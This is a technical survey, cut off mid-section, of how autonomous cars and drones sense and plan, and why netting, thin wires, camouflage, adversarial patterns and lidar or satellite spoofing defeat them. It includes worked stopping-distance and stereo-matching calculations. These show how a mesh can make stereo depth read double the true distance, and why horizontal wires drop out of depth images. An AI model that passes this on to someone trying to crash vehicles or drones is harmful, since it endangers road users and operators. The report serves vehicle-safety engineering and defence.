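# Autonomous Vision in Hostile Environments: Netting, Camouflage and Spoofing against Cars and Drones

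## How autonomous cars and drones turn sensor data into movement

An autonomous car is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft, usually a small one with four rotors, that flies without a person controlling it. Both rely on software that estimates the vehicle's position and surroundings many times a second, then chooses a movement. Engineers train much of this software on recorded examples, mostly from ordinary streets and flights. People can make the software fail by stringing up netting, painting camouflage, printing a pattern that disrupts recognition, or transmitting a false signal.

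The effect of netting, camouflage or spoofing depends on which stage of processing it disrupts. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for cars as a pipeline of separate modules for sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control, each using the output of the one before. Drones follow the same broad pattern. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, uses a single model of perception, planning and control for both cars and drones.

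### What the sensors measure

A camera records colour and texture in fine detail, but a single image does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 333 nanoseconds has travelled 100 metres out and back, and the surface is 50 metres away. Thousands of these echoes make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of measured positions. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser outline, but Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that it measures range and speed reliably even in bad weather.

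Other sensors measure the vehicle's own motion and position. An inertial measurement unit combines accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, with gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from satellite systems such as GPS or Galileo. Every sensor has weaknesses, so most designers use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate.

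Developers disagree about how many sensors an autonomous vehicle needs. Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's cars perceive the road with cameras alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla. On a small drone, the choice of sensors depends largely on weight. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a 966-gram racing drone that flew with one camera and an inertial unit and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The paper covers the whole process from camera image to motor command.

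### From pixels to objects and distances

The first step is object detection, in which a neural network takes in an image or a point cloud and outputs a list of objects. Kapse points out that each entry typically holds only a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and a class label such as "pedestrian", and the rest of the scene is not passed on. An object that fits none of the detector's classes may therefore be left off the list, and the later stages then work from a description of the road that omits it. Designers can reduce this problem. Perception modules in cars also mark out the drivable area, and segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

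A box in an image gives a direction but no distance. Depth estimation fills the gap. Lidar measures depth outright, and a pair of cameras yields it from the shift of an object between the two images. With one camera, software must infer depth, either through a network trained to do so from visual cues or from the known size of an object. The geometry behind the inference is the pinhole relation, which treats the lens as a single point through which light travels in straight lines:

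size in pixels = focal length in pixels × object size ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the distance from that point to the image plane, measured in pixel widths. Every calculation from here on uses the same example camera, whose image is 640 pixels wide and covers a horizontal view of 90 degrees. Half the image, 320 pixels, spans 45 degrees, and because the tangent of 45 degrees is 1, the focal length is also 320 pixels.

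For this camera, a car 1.8 metres wide covers about 58 pixels at 10 metres, 11.5 pixels at 50 metres and fewer than 6 at 100 metres. The same relation can be used to estimate the car's distance from its width in pixels, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the distance grows. If the detector draws the box one pixel too narrow, the calculated distance increases by less than 20 centimetres for a car at 10 metres and by nearly 5 metres for a car at 50 metres. The error from a one-pixel mistake rises roughly with the square of the distance.

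The racing drone shows the same trade-off in a real camera. Its images measured 820 by 616 pixels and covered 155 degrees horizontally, far more than the example camera, so software first had to correct the wide lens's distortion. The network that picked out the racing gates accepted only 384 by 384 pixels. Shrinking every image to fit would have cut each gate's width by more than half, making distant gates too small to detect. Bahnam and colleagues instead cropped the image around where they expected the nearest gates, and shrank it only when those gates did not fit. This recovered 36 percent more gate corners than shrinking alone on the three fastest successful flights. Because the team knew the gates' shape and size in advance, the corner positions were enough to calculate the drone's position relative to a gate.

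Tracking then links detections from successive images into tracks. It uses the detections' boxes and distances to build a history of each object and estimate its speed and heading. A tracker can keep following an object that the detector misses in a few images, and many trackers report a new object only after several detections in a row, so a single bad image often has no effect on how the car or drone moves. In a car, a prediction module extends the tracks several seconds into the future.

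### The vehicle's own position

A list of obstacles is of little use without the vehicle's own position and orientation, together called its pose. Cars commonly combine satellite navigation, inertial readings and wheel sensors with a detailed map. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, this gives a precise pose relative to the map. Drones often fly where satellite signals are poor or absent. There they can use visual-inertial odometry, which estimates motion from accelerometer and gyroscope readings and from how features shift between camera images.

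Odometry adds up small movements, so small errors add up too, which engineers call drift. If nothing corrected it, an accelerometer that constantly read 0.05 metres per second squared too high would put the position estimate off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 10 metres after twenty. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the usual remedy in racing, where the software recognises gates whose positions are on its map and uses them to reset the estimate.

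The standard tool for such corrections is the Kalman filter. It repeatedly predicts the next pose from the motion so far, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and shifts the estimate towards whichever is less uncertain. The MonoRace drone's accelerometers delivered 1,000 readings a second and its camera 90 images, so the filter ran mostly on inertial data and used the images to correct the drift. It also discarded measurements that were too far from its prediction. This and earlier checks on the gate corners let the drone complete the course even though electrical interference corrupted half of its images.

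The same filter failed when the data it relied on most was wrong. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity, which made the position estimate diverge and the drone crash. This happened twice in the seven flights of the control network that won the main event. Bahnam and colleagues fixed the problem by using accelerations from a mathematical model of the drone whenever the sensor hit its limit, though they tested the fix in only three flights.

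### Planning, control and the closed loop

Planning uses the tracked objects, their predicted paths and the vehicle's pose to produce a trajectory. Xu and colleagues separate long-term planning, such as choosing a route to a destination, from the moment-to-moment choices that keep the vehicle clear of obstacles and within the law. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking, or into rotor speeds. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) names two common kinds of controller. A proportional-integral-derivative controller makes corrections based on the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control repeatedly calculates how the vehicle would respond to different commands over a short horizon and applies the best of them.

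Each movement changes what the sensors pick up next, so the system forms a "closed loop". In Xu and colleagues' notation, the sensor readings z at time t determine the estimated state x, x determines the command u, and u helps to determine the next z. The racing drone's control network issued 500 sets of motor commands a second, five or six for every image. At its top speed of 28 metres a second, the drone travelled about 31 centimetres between images, too fast for a person to step in. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) stress in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that perception in autonomous systems generally feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so an early error can carry through to the later stages.

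Many newer cars no longer separate the stages cleanly. In an end-to-end system, engineers train the whole path from sensor data to driving commands as one network. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. End-to-end systems vary, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that they keep much internal structure and that their defining feature is training organised around the final driving behaviour. Much of the research on attacks predates this shift, and its results against a separate detector may not carry over to a network that has none. Xu and colleagues, for example, left end-to-end systems out of their review as not ready for commercial use, a judgement that is now out of date.

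### Fog, nets and false signals

Three kinds of problem can disrupt this chain, and each needs a different remedy. The first is ordinary bad conditions, such as fog, which degrade the signal without anyone intending it. In fog, a camera receives scattered light, contrast falls, and the image may not show the car ahead. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's camera-based system. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and cites glare and airborne obscurants as conditions of concern. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* specifically mentions fog and dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that its cameras were performing worse or warned the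 driver only just before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA has alleged a defect but has not yet established one. It moved the case to a more thorough engineering analysis in March 2026 and was still requesting data from Tesla in July, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

Even in perfect visibility, a detector can miss objects that were absent from its training data. If that data contained no nets, for example, the detector has no class for a net hanging across a road and may report the road as empty. Developers do work on such gaps. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that list better detection of road debris and chains, but this is Tesla's own claim and concerns objects that someone had already thought to include.

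As an example of deliberate deception, Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who feeds false laser returns to a car's lidar. Although every later stage works correctly, the detector reports an obstacle on an empty motorway, the planner responds to it, and the car brakes hard in front of the traffic behind it.

The categories partly overlap. A net is equally hard for the detector whether it blew off a lorry or an enemy hung it there. Unlike fog, though, a person who wants the vehicle to fail can study a countermeasure and choose the next obstacle to get round it.

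### How researchers describe attacks

Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its numerical weights, and can calculate which alteration does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may, for instance, design a pattern against their own model and hope that it also works on the target. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in autonomous driving. They classed two thirds of the attacks as white-box, 9 percent as black-box and the rest as "grey-box", where the attacker has partial knowledge. White-box results are better evidence of what is possible in principle than of what a stranger at the roadside could do to a commercial car.

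Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming overwhelms the real signal with noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable. A spoofed satellite receiver reports a wrong position without any sign of a fault, while a jammed one reports no position. Xu and colleagues reasonably regard jamming as cruder and easier to notice, but it still leaves a drone that relies only on satellite positioning unable to navigate.

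Researchers usually summarise a test by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. The meaning of that figure depends on the effect chosen. In single-image testing, researchers show a model one picture at a time and count wrong outputs, while in closed-loop testing they run the complete car or drone system, in simulation or in reality, and count wrong movements. If the detector misses a stop sign at 60 metres but finds it at 40, the attack succeeds in single-image testing but probably fails in closed-loop testing, because the car still has time to stop. Shen and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the studies tested the whole system, and only 7 percent did so for attacks on camera object detection, the most heavily studied target.

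### Who makes surroundings hostile

Shen and colleagues sort attacks by whether they cause a collision, a traffic offence that loses the operator money and damages its reputation, or a stranded car that blocks traffic. The likely culprits have to be inferred. A vandal, or a resident who resents robotaxis, might be content to strand a car. A fraudster might want a sudden stop and a collision to claim for. None of them is likely to have access to the software's inner workings, and all would prefer a cheap attack that leaves little trace.

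A wider range of people have a motive to interfere with drones than with cars, and often a respectable one. A householder may object to a camera over the garden, and a prison or an airport has to keep drones out. Most of them can use netting, but many countries forbid private persons to jam radio signals. In this report, "hostile" describes the effect of such measures on the machine, not whether the people using them are justified.

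Armies have the strongest motive to interfere with autonomous systems and by far the most resources. They want to hide vehicles from drones, keep drones off supply routes and deny them satellite navigation, and they can combine several methods over a wide area. They have good reason to keep their results secret, so the public evidence comes disproportionately from university experiments on cars.

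## Why recognition learned from ordinary data fails under hostile conditions

A recognition network can score well on ordinary streets and still fail when someone deliberately alters the scene. Researchers largely agree that training reduces mistakes on typical images but does not limit mistakes on other images. They disagree about why small alterations are enough to cause a mistake, and the answer would help predict whether an attack designed against one network will also work on another.

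### Average loss and worst-case loss

Engineers train a network by showing it labelled images and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input affects the output. A loss function, L, gives each answer a penalty, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the correct label and large when it does not. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss:

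minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Here x is an image and y its correct label, and the average runs over the training distribution, the mix of scenes from which the examples come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write down a different objective for a hostile setting:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

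Here δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each image, the attacker picks the change that raises the loss the most, and training has to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

If S includes making no change at all, low loss on this worst-case objective guarantees low loss on the ordinary one, but the reverse is not true. Suppose every image has a million permitted versions and the network misreads just one of them. Tests on randomly chosen versions will show an error rate of 0.0001 percent, but an attacker who can find the misread version will succeed every time. Held-out test data does not expose the problem, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data and contains the misread versions just as rarely.

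Mądry and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it got 99.2 percent of new digits right. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4 percent. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Much smaller changes can fool a network on colour photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network recognised with 98.23 percent confidence. After each pixel was changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, which a person cannot see, the network put the bird in the wrong category.

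How much a worst-case objective helps depends on which changes S contains. Researchers usually let S contain every change that alters no pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount, largely because this set is easy to compute with. A net across a road or a coat of camouflage paint changes some pixels by far more than that and leaves the rest alone, so a network that withstood every change in S could still fail on either.

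### How tiny changes add up

The simplest model of the problem is a linear classifier rather than a deep network. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is between two and three brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

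An attacker who knows the weights raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score the same way, by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the total is

30,000 × 0.0001 = 3

Random noise of the same size pushes the score up at some inputs and down at others, and most of the pushes cancel. What remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs, because the variances of independent pushes add up and the typical size is the square root of the total variance:

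√30,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.017

The aligned change therefore shifts the score about 173 times as much as the noise typically does. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, moving the score from −1.5 to +1.5 raises the probability of "pedestrian" from 18 to 82 percent. The noise typically changes that probability by about a quarter of a percentage point. To match the aligned change, the noise would have to reach 1.73 per input, more than the whole range from black to white.

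*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain why a network can tolerate camera grain but fail on a calculated change of the same strength. Training with random noise made little difference in the paper's test. A digit-reading network misread 89.4 percent of attacked images after ordinary training, and 86.2 or 90.4 percent after training with noise, depending on the kind of noise.

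The advantage of an aligned change is largest when all the weights are the same size, where it equals the square root of the number of inputs. In general, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If only 300 of the 30,000 inputs had nonzero weights, all the same size, the advantage would drop from 173 to about 17. A sharper camera doesn't necessarily make a classifier easier to attack, because with four times as many inputs and weights a quarter of the size, the aligned change still moves the score by 3.

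### Where the linear explanation breaks down

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear that an attacker should be able to fool them by measuring the slope of the loss at the original image and taking a single step along it. Engineers build these networks largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. The one-step attack worked on a range of networks. It produced the digit reader's 89.4 percent error rate, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers.

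A less linear type of network gave some support to the idea that linearity makes networks vulnerable. Its units respond only to inputs close to a learned point. It misread 55.4 percent of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent. Such networks also generalise poorly, and the team could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the data.

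Later measurements contradict the explanation's central assumption. A typical modern network consists of many linear pieces joined at the edges, and the explanation assumes that an image and its attacked copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that a line drawn in the attack direction meets more non-linearity than one drawn in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues also found damaging changes that pointed against the slope at the original image, and the match between slope and attack weakened as the permitted change grew. Local linearity explains why a single, easily computed step often succeeds, but it describes the network poorly farther from the original image. It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns no person can see.

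### Fragile features that carry real information

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the invisible patterns are real clues to an image's class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning the number tends to agree with the label y. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Many features could be useful without being robust, such as a faint texture that happens to go with one class. Ordinary training doesn't favour robust features over these, since both kinds lower the average loss.

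Their main experiment tested whether fragile features alone could teach a network to recognise objects. For each training image, the team chose a target class, altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the target's label. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with an obvious dog marked "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

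| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10 percent. The lowest row provides the strongest evidence, because every image of one class received the same wrong label, and a network that learned the visible shapes would have learned to name them wrongly. The network could score well on correctly labelled photographs only by learning the faint patterns that the attack had added. The random version is slightly weaker evidence because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, a little information from the visible features can leak into the new labels.

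If fragile features belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones. When the team trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the original network. Shared features would therefore help explain why black-box attacks can work.

Some attacks exploit quirks of one trained network rather than features that different networks share. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting points and checked whether the altered image also changed the four networks' combined answer. When an attack could change CIFAR-10 pixels by up to 3/255, about 40 percent of the successful images had little effect on the other networks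 and so probably exploited quirks. At 8/255, the share was 0.2 percent.

Crawford and colleagues made attack images designed not to carry over to other networks, then cropped, rotated, flipped and recoloured them slightly. About 86 percent went back to their correct label, whereas images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label about 95 percent of the time. A moving vehicle's camera shifts and turns between images, so an attack on the road would probably have to rely on features that different networks share. This inference comes from small digital images, and real optics and distance could change the result.

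Fragile features are hard to remove from the data. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set from the features that an attack-resistant network used, and ordinary training on it produced some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network got only 2.0 percent of images right under changes of up to 8/255, against 61.6 percent for a network trained directly on attacked images. The new network had again learned fragile features, which were apparently still present in the robust ones.

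### Too many features in too little space

A more recent explanation is that attacks exploit how a network stores its features. A layer with 500 units can represent far more than 500 features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition, but the features then interfere with one another. For example, three features in a two-dimensional layer can sit 120 degrees apart. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, adding one unit of the first lowers the reading of each of the other two by half a unit. On ordinary images few features are active together and the errors stay small, but an attack can activate many at once so that the errors add up in one direction.

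Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks with a deliberately narrow layer, for which they could calculate the most damaging change to the input in advance. Attacks found by trial closely matched the predicted changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. As separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5 to 98 percent. They found the same geometric signs in image classifiers with several layers.

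Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and they present it as a complement to the older explanations. Two smaller studies suggest how it might fit with fragile features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, measured about twice as much interference in ordinary networks as in attack-resistant ones. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that training against attacks makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. In an artificial dataset where the fragile features were known beforehand, the network dropped exactly those features. This may not hold for photographs of streets.

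### Shortcuts that work until the scene changes

None of these accounts explains well the failures that require no calculation, such as not recognising a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many such failures to shortcuts, which are rules that work on data resembling the training set but fail when conditions differ. Networks that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach because they learned to rely on grass as a clue. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

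Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A simple network did very well on new drawings that followed the same pattern. When position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Either feature was enough to classify the training drawings, so the network could not have learned from them which one the researchers intended. A convolutional network would have avoided this particular shortcut because it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

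Networks trained on photographs can learn subtler shortcuts, such as relying on texture. Standard networks tend to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because texture alone was usually enough to tell animals apart in training. Painting a vehicle or covering it with foliage changes the texture and background but leaves the shape much the same, so a person can remove a network's best clues without knowing anything about its weights.

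The shortcut account covers both ordinary distribution shift and deliberate attack, and Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcuts. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe also fit the definition of a shortcut, because they predict labels well on ordinary test images. But the account does not predict how large a change a network can withstand, and researchers often identify a shortcut only after it has failed. The feature and interference explanations have been tested more precisely on calculated patterns, but the shortcut account is more useful for netting and paint, which change the image substantially and require no computation.

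### Fixed class lists and misplaced confidence

An unfamiliar object causes a different difficulty, because the correct answer may not be on the network's list. A classifier usually produces one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of class i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

The probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes must add up to 1. If its only classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and their scores are 4, 1 and 0, softmax converts these to roughly 94, 5 and 2 percent. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The classifier may therefore report a car with 94 percent confidence even when it has found little evidence for any of the three classes.

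Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained to recognise digits and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50 percent. The network made this error on 98.35 percent of 10,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent in its mistakes. Giving each digit an independent yes-or-no output, so that the network could reject all ten, lowered the error rate only to 68 percent. The output format therefore explained only part of the problem, and the rest came from the network's near-linear behaviour, which tends to produce more extreme scores as inputs move further from the training data.

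Adding a class for "none of these" may not solve the problem, because the network must learn that class from examples too. The same team trained a network until it rejected all the random noise, then adjusted noise images slightly towards a chosen digit, and the network accepted them again. These were small networks from 2014, and noise is a poor substitute for a net across a road, but the experiment shows that learning to reject one kind of unfamiliar input may not carry over to another.

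Object detectors, unlike simple classifiers, can miss an unfamiliar object entirely because they typically discard candidate boxes that score below a threshold. Training can encourage this. If a net appears in some training images but the annotators had no label for it, the standard procedure treats that area as background and penalises the network for reporting anything there. The planner then gets no warning of the net, not even a low-confidence report. In other cases, the detector may assign the object to the nearest class on its list, for example by labelling a load of pipes on a trailer as a lorry. A car will at least brake for the mislabelled pipes, but it may not brake for an object its detector has missed.

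Engineers can adjust confidence scores so that about 90 percent of the detections reported with 90 percent confidence are correct. But they make that adjustment using ordinary data, and it holds only on average, so it doesn't guarantee accurate scores on the particular images an attacker chooses.

### Does a larger model help?

Developers increasingly build on large general-purpose vision models and on vision-language models, which combine images with text. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list several that researchers have adapted for driving, some for perception and some for planning. A vision-language model can describe things for which nobody wrote a class label, so it may get around the limits of a fixed list of classes. However, the object must still be visible in the image, and the model can produce a fluent but wrong description, just as a classifier can assign a wrong label with high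 confidence.

A model's robustness to natural shift is weak evidence of its robustness to attack, and vice versa. To measure robustness to natural shift, researchers use images that differ from the training data but were not designed to fool the model. Geirhos and colleagues cite ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur, and ObjectNet, which varies background, rotation and viewpoint. To measure robustness to attack, researchers search for the change to each image that is most likely to make the particular model fail.

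More varied training data should help with natural shift because fewer conditions are then new to the model. The benefit is limited, however, because Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts. Most photographs of cows, for example, show them on grass, however many one collects.

The case that a larger network is safer from attack is weaker. Mądry and colleagues found that enlarging a network trained only on ordinary images made it somewhat more resistant to one-step attacks, mainly when the changes to the images were small. A larger network also did better when trained on attacked images, but its size did not replace that training. Even then, their enlarged CIFAR-10 network classified only 45.8 percent of images correctly under their strongest attack, compared with 87.3 percent of ordinary images.

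Recent work gives little reason to expect this weakness to disappear in larger models. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues concluded in a 2025 review that general-purpose models bring the known weaknesses of conventional vision networks into autonomous systems along with their strengths. Stevinson and colleagues found signs of interference in vision transformers, the type of network behind many large vision models, though the ones they tested were small and most had an artificially narrow layer. They also note that modern networks commonly have more features to represent than dimensions to hold them. The language model Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 4,096 dimensions in its main internal representation and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 entries. None of this measures how a large driving model behaves under attack. To show that such a model resists attack, a developer would have to attack it directly,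 since good results in rain or in an unfamiliar city would not show this.

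## Netting, wires and chains: obstacles too thin to see reliably

A network can recognise an obstacle only if the sensor records some trace of it, and a thin obstacle often leaves almost none. A thin obstacle here means any wire, strand, chain or mesh that takes up only a few pixels, or less than one, at the distance where avoidance must begin. This limit is geometric, so more training data helps only where the sensor has recorded something to learn from.

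### How much of a strand reaches the image

The distance at which a drone must notice an obstacle depends on its speed, its braking and the delay before the brakes act:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A drone flying at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 10 m/s², travels 1 metre before it starts to slow and 5 metres while slowing, so it needs 6 metres. At that distance a strand 1 millimetre thick covers, in the example camera with its focal length of 320 pixels,

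320 × 0.001 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05 pixels

The strand would not fill a whole pixel until the drone was 32 centimetres away, about three hundredths of a second before impact. Slower flight helps a great deal because the drone needs less distance to stop. At 2 m/s the same drone stops within 40 centimetres, and at that distance the strand covers 0.8 of a pixel. At 20 m/s it needs 22 metres to stop, and at that distance the strand covers less than 0.015 of a pixel.

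A strand narrower than a pixel still changes the image slightly, because the pixel records an average of the strand and the background. Against a background with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, a black strand at 6 metres lowers the pixel by about 11 levels. A grey strand with a brightness of 150 lowers it by less than 3, which camera noise can easily hide.

The strand's length partly makes up for this. The strand darkens every pixel along its path, while noise varies at random from pixel to pixel. Summed over 100 pixels, the strand's effect increases a hundredfold but the noise typically only tenfold, because random noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The Hough transform, a classic line-finding method, uses this by counting how many pixels support each possible straight line in the image. However, branches, roof edges and brickwork also form lines, and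 the strands of a hanging net sag and bend.

### What smaller images and coarse maps remove

Recognition networks often work on a smaller image than the camera produces. If software averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one, the strand fills only one of the block's four columns, so the black strand's contrast falls from 11 levels to fewer than 3. Averaging also reduces random noise, but it reduces background texture much less and leaves only a quarter as many pixels along the strand to add up. Some software instead keeps one pixel in every few and discards the rest, so a vertical strand either keeps its full contrast or disappears.

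Shrinking the image can also obscure a mesh's pattern. An image needs at least two pixels per repeat to represent a regular pattern. A mesh with strands 5 centimetres apart repeats every 2.7 pixels at 6 metres, but halving the image's width and height reduces this to 1.3 pixels. The mesh then blurs into a faint darkening of the whole area or shows up as false, coarser stripes.

Many networks shrink the data again internally, through pooling layers that replace each small block of values with a single value. In *DROAN*, a 2018 system for avoiding wires, Dubey, Madaan and Scherer point out that pooling discards the information needed to locate a thin wire, and that this information is hard to recover in later layers. Their wire detector avoided downsampling by using dilated filters, which combine pixels spaced some distance apart to cover a wide area at full resolution.

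The obstacle map can omit a wire that the sensor detected. Many drones collect depth readings in an occupancy grid, which divides space into cubes and estimates how likely each cube is to contain something. A reading that ends in a cube raises the estimate, and one that passes through lowers it. A 1-millimetre wire across a 20-centimetre cube blocks only about one in 200 of the rays that cross the cube. Even a perfect sensor would therefore return 199 readings of free space for each reading of the wire, and a map that weighted them equally would mark the cube as empty.

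Dubey and colleagues halved the weight of readings that marked space as free or hidden, so that their system would clear space more cautiously. Halving the weight would not be nearly enough in this example. Smaller cubes would help, but shrinking them from 20 centimetres to 1 centimetre would multiply their number by 8,000.

### Two failures of stereo depth

A stereo pair measures distance from the disparity, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the two images:

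distance = baseline × focal length ÷ disparity

If two of the example cameras have a baseline (the distance between them) of 10 centimetres, an object at 6 metres has a disparity of 0.1 × 320 ÷ 6 ≈ 5.3 pixels. Software can measure this well when the object has distinct features. Dubey and colleagues tested their stereo camera on a chequered board and found a typical error of 0.23 pixels, which for the example pair would mean a distance error of about 26 centimetres at 6 metres. With wires and mesh, matching points between the two images is harder than measuring the disparity.

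A wire parallel to a stereo pair's baseline, the line between its two cameras, gives no usable match. Most stereo pairs sit side by side, so the software searches for each match along a horizontal row. Every point on a horizontal wire looks the same, so all the possible disparities fit equally well. Only the wire's ends, or something attached to it, would show which disparity is correct. Dubey and colleagues warn that such a wire can lie directly in the drone's path and still be missing from the depth image.

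The problem remains when the wire is slightly tilted. If the wire slopes by 5 degrees and the software's estimate of its height in the image is off by half a pixel, the disparity is wrong by 0.5 ÷ tan 5° ≈ 5.7 pixels, more than the disparity of an object at 6 metres. At 45 degrees, the same mistake produces an error of only half a pixel. Mounting the cameras one above the other would solve the problem for horizontal wires but create it for vertical ones.

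A regular mesh gives too many matches instead of none. At 6 metres, the strands of a 5-centimetre mesh are 2.67 pixels apart in each image, so software can easily pair a strand with its neighbour:

| Match | Disparity | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct strand | 5.33 pixels | 6 m |
| Neighbour on one side | 8.00 pixels | 4 m |
| Neighbour on the other side | 2.67 pixels | 12 m |

The 4-metre reading makes the drone brake early, which loses time but is fairly harmless. The 12-metre reading is dangerous because the error does not correct itself as the drone approaches. Disparity and the strand spacing in the image grow in proportion, so for this mesh and baseline the same one-strand mismatch always doubles the measured distance. A drone that started braking at an apparent 6 metres would really be 3 metres away and would hit the mesh at 7.7 m/s.

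A drone would seldom make the same mismatch throughout its approach. Knots, tears and sagging make some matches unique, and many stereo programs reject a match when another fits almost as well. Rejection leaves a hole in the depth image, and what the drone does next depends on whether its planner treats missing depth as free space. The software can also confuse strands only if they are visible in the images. With 1-millimetre strands at 6 metres, it would more often match the background, so confusing one strand with another is mainly a risk with thicker mesh or at closer range.

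### Why lidar and depth cameras report the background

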